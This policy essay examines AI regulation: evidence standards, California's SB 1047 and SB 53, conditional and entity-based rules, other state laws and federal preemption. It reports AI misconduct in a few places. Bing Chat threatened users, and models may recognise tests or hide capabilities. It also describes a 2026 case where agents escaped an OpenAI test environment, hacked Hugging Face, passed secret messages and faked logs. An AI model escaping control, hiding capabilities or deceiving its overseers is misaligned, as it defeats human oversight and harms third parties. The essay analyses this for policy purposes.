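Casper and colleagues mainly argue that a high standard of evidence can prevent people from gathering that evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot, Bing Chat, that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never publicly explained the decisions that led to it, so other developers could not learn from them. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily see whether a model makes openly hostile remarks about a group of people, but subtler bias in its associations may survive after the remarks stop.

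A good safety record can mislead too. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before the launch that destroyed it. The absence of a disaster doesn't prove that a technology is safe, but it doesn't suggest danger either, since safe technologies also have clean records. Legislators should therefore look for other evidence to judge how serious the risk is.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules help people find out what they need to know.

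Casper and colleagues list fifteen such measures. Most would make developers document something, such as their risk assessments, their security or how they would shut a system down. Others would protect whistleblowers, require reports of serious incidents or set up a government institute to study AI. They compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and judged that the European Union had nine of the measures fully in place, while the United States had one, its AI Safety Institute. None of the seven let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors, as SB 1047 would have done.

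Supporters' best argument for compulsory documentation is based on how lawsuits work. Lawyers often warn companies against writing down a product's dangers, because an injured customer's lawyer could later show the document to a jury. Companies therefore have a reason not to keep records when the choice is theirs. If the law makes every developer assess its models and keep the results, a developer can no longer protect itself by keeping no records, and a court can ask why its assessment was worse than other developers'.

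Casper and colleagues are less convincing about costs. They say that a registration rule covering too many companies would create some unnecessary paperwork, which is negligible compared with the risks. That may be true of registration, but outside audits cost more. Process rules and substantive rules also overlap. SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety protocol, which is a process rule, and banned them from releasing unreasonably risky models, which is a substantive one. The state would have used the protocol to help decide whether a developer had broken the ban.

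Developers may fear that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. This is a good answer for a legislator, but it won't reassure a company that expects the information to reflect badly on it.

### California's report

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes to lead a study of how California should govern AI. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared that June. Li had also signed the original article calling for evidence-based policy, and Chayes and Cuéllar co-wrote the *Science* version with her, as the reference list in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) shows.

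Bommasani and colleagues counted historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, and did not ask California to wait for proof of harm. They noted that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. They also found that the evidence had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

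Three of the historical cases went badly. The first is the internet, whose designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another. By 1976, researchers had documented 339 computer crimes with an average loss of $544,000 and had suggested ways to make systems more secure. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses he had exposed were still there when the internet became a commercial network.

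Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should act during a policy window, a short period when political attention makes a new law possible, before early choices become hard to change. The internet is a good example of such entrenchment but weaker evidence for early regulation. The open design that left it with security flaws also produced many of its benefits, and nobody knows whether a security law in 1976 would have fixed the flaws or held back the network.

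In the other two cases, companies hid what they knew. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for campaigns that emphasized doubt. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each packet, while a bill in South Dakota had proposed a skull and crossbones. Weaker federal rules then displaced the states' attempts to go further. In the energy industry, a 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps, yet in 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the risk.

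Bommasani and colleagues say they don't mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies. Tobacco companies also largely knew the answer they were hiding from the public. AI developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, but they may not know whether those models could cause a catastrophe. Requiring them to publish what they know would therefore have limited benefit, and requiring them to test for catastrophic risks may matter more.

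The report also describes successes such as seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968. In 1984, 65% of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them. Federal officials now estimate that belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over four decades, and they did not make cars less useful for transport. Bommasani and colleagues admit that society will have much less time to settle its arguments about AI.

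Bommasani and colleagues mainly recommended starting with transparency. In 2024, the leading developers scored an average of 31% on an index of disclosure for what they did to reduce risks, and 15% for their models' effects on society. Governments need this information to buy AI systems sensibly, write better rules and decide where to enforce them. But the tobacco case showed that companies can mislead people even when the facts are available, so Bommasani and colleagues also wanted outside experts to check developers' claims, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm after release. They advised legislators to let officials change what a threshold measures as well as its value, which would have helped with the compute thresholds. California enacted SB 53, a transparency law, later in 2025.

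The report answered part of Newsom's demand for evidence, but it didn't say what finding would justify anything stricter than transparency.

### Counting the false alarms

People who want more evidence often say that cautious governments regulate things that turn out to be harmless. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter the European Environment Agency published in 2013, Hansen and Tickner checked how often this had happened in public health and the environment. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, collecting 88 cases that someone had described as needless regulation.

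A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had taken measures against a suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence", which starts at 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. The search for evidence on each case began with reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then moved to national reviews, and then to individual studies.

Only four of the 88 passed. About a third concerned real risks, such as acid rain. Scientists had not settled another third, including the health effects of mobile phones. Regulators had not acted on some of the others. For example, many parents feared the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, but health agencies kept recommending it.

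One of the four cases was the 1976 American campaign against swine flu. After an outbreak at an army base in New Jersey, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, at a cost of $135 million. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and the programme led to some deaths. The other three were a warning label on saccharin, the planting of extra maize in 1971 against a blight that did not return, and regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs.

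Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms should not stop governments from taking precautions. They found only 4 genuine false alarms among 88 cases that critics had listed, which shows that the critics' lists were unreliable. That rate can't be applied to precautionary rules in general, because the cases were a collection of complaints and not a sample of all such rules. Their definition also puts the burden of proof on the critics. A case that scientists have not settled does not count as a false alarm, and there were about seven times as many unsettled cases as genuine false alarms.

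Applying the result to AI raises further problems. Scientists can study one chemical for decades, but by the time they have shown that an AI model is harmless, its developer has usually replaced it. The definition of a false alarm also covers only risks that turn out not to exist. Anthropic thought the risk behind SB 1047 was real but complained that the July version might lock in poor ways of dealing with it. A law like that would not count as a false alarm, however badly it worked. The irradiation case may be the most relevant to licensing, since people lost the benefits of a safe technology while regulators hesitated to approve it.

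### Regulating companies instead of models

A legislature that acts without much evidence can choose a form of law that depends less on what it doesn't know. Dean Ball, who in 2024 had argued for waiting, proposed one with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argue that a law should cover the companies at the frontier, whatever models those companies are building. As an example, they draft a rule for any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

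Part of their case is that training computation is becoming hard to define. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, and lawmakers would have to decide whether that computation counts. They would also have to decide how to treat training runs that fail and restart, and models that keep learning after release. Two states might decide differently, so the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the other.

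Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A company might fail to stop a foreign government from stealing its research secrets, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. If the law regulated companies instead of models, a company could report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found and the tests it had run, and no court would have to decide whether an updated model was a new one.

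Companies might try to escape a law for the biggest spenders by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this trick in banking and employment law, and that there are too few frontier developers for anyone to hide easily. They say they have no very good answer to another objection, that if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, the law will miss the companies that make them. DeepSeek's R1 had already shown how quickly a developer that spent less could approach the frontier, at least in mathematics and programming.

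A spending threshold would need some revision as budgets grow, but it is easier to keep up to date than a compute threshold because legislators can follow company budgets more easily than changes in training methods. The threshold determines only who has to obey the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that the duties could range from basic disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power stations undergo, and that the two of them might disagree about which to choose.

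### Rules that wait for a trigger

A legislature enacts a conditional rule now, but its duties begin only when a stated event occurs or a stated capability appears. In 2024, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a similar idea for developers called "if-then commitments". For instance, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must have certain protections in place before releasing it. A conditional law would let a legislature use a policy window without burdening anyone until the danger appeared.

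In his July 2025 essay *A Moving Target*, Leicht thinks laws that take effect only when a trigger is met work much better in theory than in practice. If the trigger is an expert panel's judgement, companies can't tell when the law will apply to them. If the trigger is a particular test, developers can manipulate the result, for example by making a model hide what it can do. He adds that politicians get little credit for a law that does nothing when they pass it. He gives no examples of this, and the lack of credit may matter less when voters are already frightened.

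His objection to tests has become stronger since he made it. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models can recognise when they are being tested. If so, even an honest developer may get the wrong answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan also pointed out that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings new duties.

In the earlier illustration, suppose that writing a conditional rule adds 0.5 to the expected loss and that, if the danger is real, the trigger brings a good rule into force 30% of the time. With a 20% chance of harm and a 50% chance of passing a good law later, plain waiting has an expected loss of 11.8. The conditional rule lowers this to about 9.8, because the legislature can still try to pass a law if the trigger fails. But if companies cite the trigger's failure to activate as evidence of safety, and this halves the chance of passing a good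 law, the expected loss rises to about 12.7, which is worse than plain waiting. These figures leave out losses from triggers that activate when there is no danger.

The companies' own practice suggests a partial remedy. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A legislature could likewise make a duty apply unless the developer shows that its model lacks the dangerous ability, so that a developer would gain nothing by skipping the test. American officials faced the same choice about who should supply the proof when they considered lead in 1925. Requiring proof from developers would burden some whose models are harmless, and it would miss dangerous models whose test results understated their abilities. The developers in 2025 also acted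 voluntarily and judged their own results, which they might do less candidly if the law attached expensive duties to the answer.

A conditional rule must also take effect quickly enough once triggered. In 1976, a member of the committee advising on swine flu suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few others thought the stored vaccine would take too long to distribute. In hindsight storage would have been the better choice, but their worry was reasonable, because in 1957 flu had already spread widely when doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses. A conditional AI law that relied on skilled inspectors would also take effect too slowly if nobody had hired them beforehand.

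### Preparing to regulate

In their 2026 essay *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build the ability to regulate AI well, starting with inspectors, so that they can use it if the need becomes clear. They think AI may change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within about ten years, and that nobody yet knows how best to govern it. They reject leaving safety to the market, because companies under pressure to move fast will spend too little on it. They also reject strict precautionary rules, which could drive development abroad and would have to address risks that nobody can yet specify.

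In practice, governments would protect whistleblowers, share information with allies, train officials to test models and require developers to report on their models. They would also write legal definitions that agencies can update, and publish voluntary standards for protecting model weights from theft. Taxpayers would pay most of the cost. The most persuasive part of the argument is that expertise takes years to build, as the slow timetable for SB 1047's audits suggests.

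Winter and Bullock go too far when they say that almost anything that improves the odds even slightly is worth its cost. If the benefit is large enough, that reasoning would justify nearly any programme, including one that crowded out a better one. Their proposal also helps more with the knowledge problem than with the power problem, because a well-staffed agency can tell a legislature what to do but can't supply the votes. A definition that officials can easily improve is also easy for a later government to weaken, as happened to other flexible rules for AI.

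Leicht supports transparency and better-equipped government too, but he doubts that rules designed to fit any kind of AI can settle the largest questions. Even a broad rule such as liability depends on how the technology turns out. Courts can treat an AI system much like an ordinary product if people direct it, but responsibility is harder to assign when a system acts largely by itself. He admits he would not know what ideal policy to recommend to the American government, because he can't tell whether it should regulate models, systems or companies, or whether it should set rules in advance or rely on penalties afterwards.

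Ball and Ramakrishnan give a reasonable answer to whom to regulate. Leicht's broader objection still holds, because none of these proposals says how safe a frontier model must be or who may decide that a risk is worth taking. A transparency law can reveal that a company accepts a 1% chance of disaster, but someone must still decide whether to allow that risk.

That is a reason to put off a comprehensive law, but Leicht does not claim that waiting is safe. He points out that a government can't tell from a company's computer chips what kind of AI the company will build next, and that by the time the effects show up in employment or economic growth, it may be too late to respond. He asks researchers to find reliable signs that a technical approach will last, or to design conditional rules that politicians would want to pass, neither of which he had in July 2025.

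## SB 53 in 2025 and the state laws that followed it

Scott Wiener introduced another AI safety bill, SB 53, in January 2025. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It is a transparency law and does not set an acceptable level of risk. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, and a Utah legislator tried to pass one.

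### Whom the law covers

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Like the European total, it excludes the computation used to run the finished model.

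A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model or started to. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue is fairly easy to check, but a start-up can spend a great deal of investors' money on training before it earns anything.

Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, and they must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But the Act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company could ignore these duties without risking a fine under the Act.

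The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

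### What a large developer must do

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects model weights from theft. The California State Assembly noted in an analysis of the bill that it sets no particular standards for any of these subjects. A developer with a lax framework would comply as long as it followed that framework.

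The Act makes such promises binding, because a company that breaks its own framework can be fined. But the company can rewrite the framework, and then has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The internal assessments matter because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it. In a release, Wiener's office contrasted the law's public disclosures with the European AI Act, under which developers show their safety plans privately to a government agency.

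Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The Act also protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A large developer must run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and tell each employee who files one, every month, what the developer has done about it.

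Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company liable to pay it.

Every year from 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Only the legislature can make the changes.

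### What survived from SB 1047

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue over $500 million | Changed |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow a protocol | Write, publish and follow a framework | Kept |
| Report on each new model | No separate public report | Public summary of risk assessments | Added |
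| Reasonable care | General duty to take it | No such duty | Dropped |
| Unreasonably risky models | No release, and no internal use except for training and testing | No ban; summaries of internal risk assessments go to the state | Dropped |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No such duty | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None; the framework describes any use of outside assessors | Dropped |
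| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Mostly weakened |
| Whistleblowers | Employees generally | Employees responsible for serious risks | Weakened |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%; only after harm, theft or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation; no harm needed | Smaller, but available earlier |
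| Revising thresholds | An agency revises the compute thresholds | An agency advises the legislature | Weakened |

Under SB 53, the state can fine a company for ignoring its own safety plan before anything goes wrong, so the law is not simply a weaker SB 1047. Anthropic had objected to such early penalties in 2024, when SB 1047 would have had the state judge the plans itself. SB 53 avoids that problem by letting each company write the standard it must meet.

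The drawback is that nobody outside the company decides whether the standard is high enough. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that the Act "merely provides disclosure of intentions", and noted that SB 1047's release ban, audits and regulatory board would have scored better. Wiener also stressed in his release that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. But existing law still applies, since the Act states that its duties are in addition to a developer's other legal obligations.

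### Why it passed

SB 53 had about as much support in the legislature as SB 1047. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8, compared with 30 to 9 for the earlier bill. The narrower text therefore seems to have done more to win over the governor and some of the industry than to win over senators.

Newsom had more reason to sign this time. The expert report he had commissioned after the veto recommended starting with transparency, and SB 53 cites that report in its opening findings. The bill also left out the provisions that had worried companies most. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the Act in his signing statement as a blueprint for other states while the country lacked a comprehensive federal framework.

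According to the California Legislature, the sponsors of SB 53 were Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The first two had also campaigned for SB 1047, when Encode was called Encode Justice. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only hesitant support, endorsed SB 53.

OpenAI's position is less clear than some news reports suggest. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* incorrectly states that it opposed SB 53, which Wiener had not yet written. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI asked Newsom to align state rules with federal and international ones and warned about the drawbacks of a patchwork. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* points out that the letter did not mention SB 53 by name.

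Companies still won changes to the bill. A California State Assembly analysis from July 2025 describes a version that would have covered developers with revenue above $100 million and required them to disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency. By September, the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million and the shutdown disclosure was gone. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

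Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praised the Act for relying on disclosure and incident reports instead of technical requirements or approval before release. Legislators could then write rules for "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". That hope was reasonable, but it depended on the Act making developers disclose risks as they appeared.

### The first year

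According to the Act's findings, the largest developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. In December 2025 Anthropic published one written for the Act. It is much harder to find out whether developers follow their frameworks, and a company that writes its own standard can benefit from writing it vaguely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI said it had complied and called the framework's wording ambiguous.

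Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

There is no public count of incident reports. Developers file them confidentially through a portal (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*), and the Act exempts the reports from California's public records law. Cal OES, the state's Office of Emergency Services, must produce a yearly summary from 1 January 2027. Johnson (2025) reported that the summary will be anonymous, so the public will not learn which models were involved.

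The first big test came in July 2026, when AI agents (models that use software tools with little supervision) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

The law's text mostly supports him. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if it involves more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The agents injured nobody. Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

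It is more debatable whether one other reporting requirement applies. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, except in evaluations designed to elicit such deception. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. The exception may not apply, because OpenAI was testing how well they could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. The state would still have to decide whether their behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Snow spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings, but his office was still defending the narrow duty in September, when it told Mission Local that the Act was "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

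However the definition is read, it fits the Act's purpose poorly. Legislators wanted evidence that would help them prevent a catastrophe, but for most incidents they required a report only after people had been hurt. An escape that injures nobody is the kind of warning they needed. According to Mission Local, similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta also fell outside the reporting duty.

Wiener believes, probably correctly, that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. The bill would have required a report when a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested, or when important controls failed, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A company could have disputed whether the risk had increased, but the duty to report would not have depended on anyone being killed or injured.

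The public learned about the hack from Hugging Face, OpenAI and the outside investigators OpenAI gave access to. The investigators agreed to examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

The state learned more by using older legal powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November. His complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is correct, the public knew of only about a third of these incidents even though a transparency law had been in force for most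 of a year.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. That law prohibits unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it, but neither account of the case mentions SB 53. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

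OpenAI had already asked California on 22 August to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another company's security. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the annual review covers only the definitions that determine which models and companies the Act applies to. It does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident", which failed in July.

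### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. That version of the RAISE Act was closer to SB 1047 and would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. New York adopted the $500 million revenue test, kept the 10^26 threshold and required developers to publish a safety framework. It dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. But developers must report incidents within 72 hours, instead of the 15 days SB 53 allows, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will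 oversee them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes Alex Bores, the New York bill's author, as having built on Wiener's SB 53. That is true of the version Hochul signed, but the version the legislature first passed was stricter than SB 53, so copying the California law made New York's weaker.

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which KTVU calls the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors. The law keeps California's general approach, in which developers manage their own risks and disclose how they do it, and adds annual independent audits from 2028. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, counts it among the frameworks that SB 53 inspired.

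Those audits will begin two years after SB 1047's would have. A former OpenAI employee similarly estimated, in comments to Mission Local, that SB 1047 would have advanced state AI policy by about two years. If auditors check a developer against its own framework, they can discover broken promises, but they will still pass a developer that promised little.

In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which would have required developers of frontier models to publish safety plans. Like SB 53, it relied on disclosure, but it also required plans to protect children. The White House opposed the bill in February 2026, even though it was modest and its sponsor belonged to the president's party. The bill died when the session ended in March.

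*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. This pattern fits SB 1047, SB 53 and the two versions of RAISE well. But modest bills can fail too, as in Utah, and a state can go beyond what California required, as in Illinois.

### California returns to audits

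Wiener said in February 2026 that audits might return under California's next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). They began to return sooner, in September, when Newsom signed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan.

Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) summarises SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems and models. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Both laws concern those who assess AI systems in general, not only the frontier models that SB 53 covers.

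Neither law appears to require frontier developers to hire an auditor, since an expert panel convened by Newsom was still recommending compulsory audits in November. But the two laws address a practical problem with SB 1047, whose binding rules for auditors would not have been ready until a year after the audits began. California is now establishing who can audit before it requires audits.

The panel also worried about auditors' independence. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories that hire them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself. This would also be a sensible precaution for Illinois, since Collingridge's complaint about experts who serve the organisations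 that pay them applies to audits.

### A foothold and a template

The state laws support both views of SB 53. Audits are the best evidence that SB 53 was a foothold for stricter laws. It left them out, Illinois added them ten months later with SB 315, and California has begun to prepare for them. Illinois legislators usually finish their regular session by the end of May, so they had very probably passed SB 315 before anyone knew about the Hugging Face hack. The move to stricter laws therefore seems to have begun before the hack.

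In California it is harder to separate the effect of the Act from that of the hack, because an attack by 700 AI agents might well have changed people's minds without any earlier law. Bauer-Kahan's committee held another hearing on 27 October, this time on the results of SB 53, and she promised a "comprehensive" package of bills (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). In 2024 Anthropic had worried that the attorney general might use court orders too freely, but in October 2026 it told Newsom that courts should be able to block AI systems that posed severe risks.

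SB 53 did give legislators a specific gap to fix. An official had to say publicly whether the hack was reportable, and his answer showed that one of the law's definitions was too narrow. In November the governor's panel recommended cutting the reporting deadline to 48 hours and requiring developers to report more kinds of incident. It also recommended compulsory audits, state safety standards, proof that developers can shut down their models, and state authority to order a shutdown in an emergency. Several of these proposals would restore provisions of SB 1047 that SB 53 had dropped, and some go further. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom wanted the legislature to pass the panel's proposals before he left office.

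New York now shares California's 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test, which is evidence that SB 53 has served as a template. If California's Department of Technology recommends a better definition in 2027, adopting it would make the state's law differ from New York's. SB 53 also directs the department to align its recommendations with any federal definition that is consistent with the Act's purposes. These are early signs of legal lock-in, although nobody has yet tried and failed to change the definitions.

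In February 2026 Wiener said that SB 53 would make a good national standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had already warned against copying it without changes. Congress would find it much harder than California's legislature does to change which developers the law covers and which incidents they must report. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, so it can act on a department's advice fairly quickly, while Congress can take years to make a change that almost everyone supports, as it has with the 180-day rule for email. A federal version would therefore need an agency with the power to change those rules.

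## The federal attempts to freeze or replace state AI laws

Congress could copy California's SB 53 without displacing it, but most federal proposals since 2025 would also have stopped states from regulating AI themselves. Federal law preempts state law when it displaces it. A federal ceiling bars state rules that are stricter than the federal ones, while a federal floor displaces only weaker state rules.

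### Ten years without state rules

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led an attempt to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The House passed the moratorium, and a version of it went into the Senate's budget bill. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC and opposed the measure, wrote in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that states that enforced AI regulations would have lost federal funding. Supporters of the moratorium said they were removing barriers to American leadership in AI, and technology companies had complained for years about a patchwork of state laws. The moratorium offered no federal rules in place of the state ones, which also implied that state rules were premature.

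The economic case for waiting doesn't support a moratorium of this kind. The owner of the forest gains by waiting because she can still choose once she knows what the forest is worth. Under the moratorium, a state that found clear evidence of danger in 2027 would have had to give up federal money or wait until 2035 to act on it. Congress could have ended the moratorium sooner, but only by passing another law.

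States would also have learned less under the moratorium. California enacted SB 53 three months after the Senate voted on it. If the state had been unable to enforce the law, officials might never have discovered that its definition of a reportable incident was too narrow.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to remove the moratorium. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans had opposed the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. But opposition to preemption in general was weaker than the vote suggests. By September Cruz was calling the idea "not at all dead". In March 2026 Blackburn herself proposed a bill that combined preemption with protections for children, artists and conservative speech. She seems to have objected to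 displacing state laws without getting anything in return.

### An executive order and a framework

After another attempt through the annual defence bill failed, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, Broadband Breakfast reports. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It required the Commerce Department to list those laws and called on Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026).

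The order therefore targeted state laws before a federal standard existed to replace them. Butler pointed out that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, so the order could work only through the courts, federal money and the caution of state politicians. Its results were mixed. Colorado replaced its AI Act while the Justice Department was supporting a lawsuit against it. In Utah, the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's "unfixable" bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). But Connecticut and Illinois both enacted AI laws in 2026.

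An executive order is easy to reverse. Six senators introduced a bill to repeal this one in March 2026, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* (2026). A later president could also revoke it in a day. But reversing the order would not revive state bills that legislators had abandoned in the meantime.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, and their rules for their own use of AI. The framework also opposed a new federal rule-making body for AI and favoured existing regulators and industry standards. This would be a poor combination for frontier models, because states would lose much of their power to fill gaps in the rules and no federal agency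 would have the specific job of finding those gaps.

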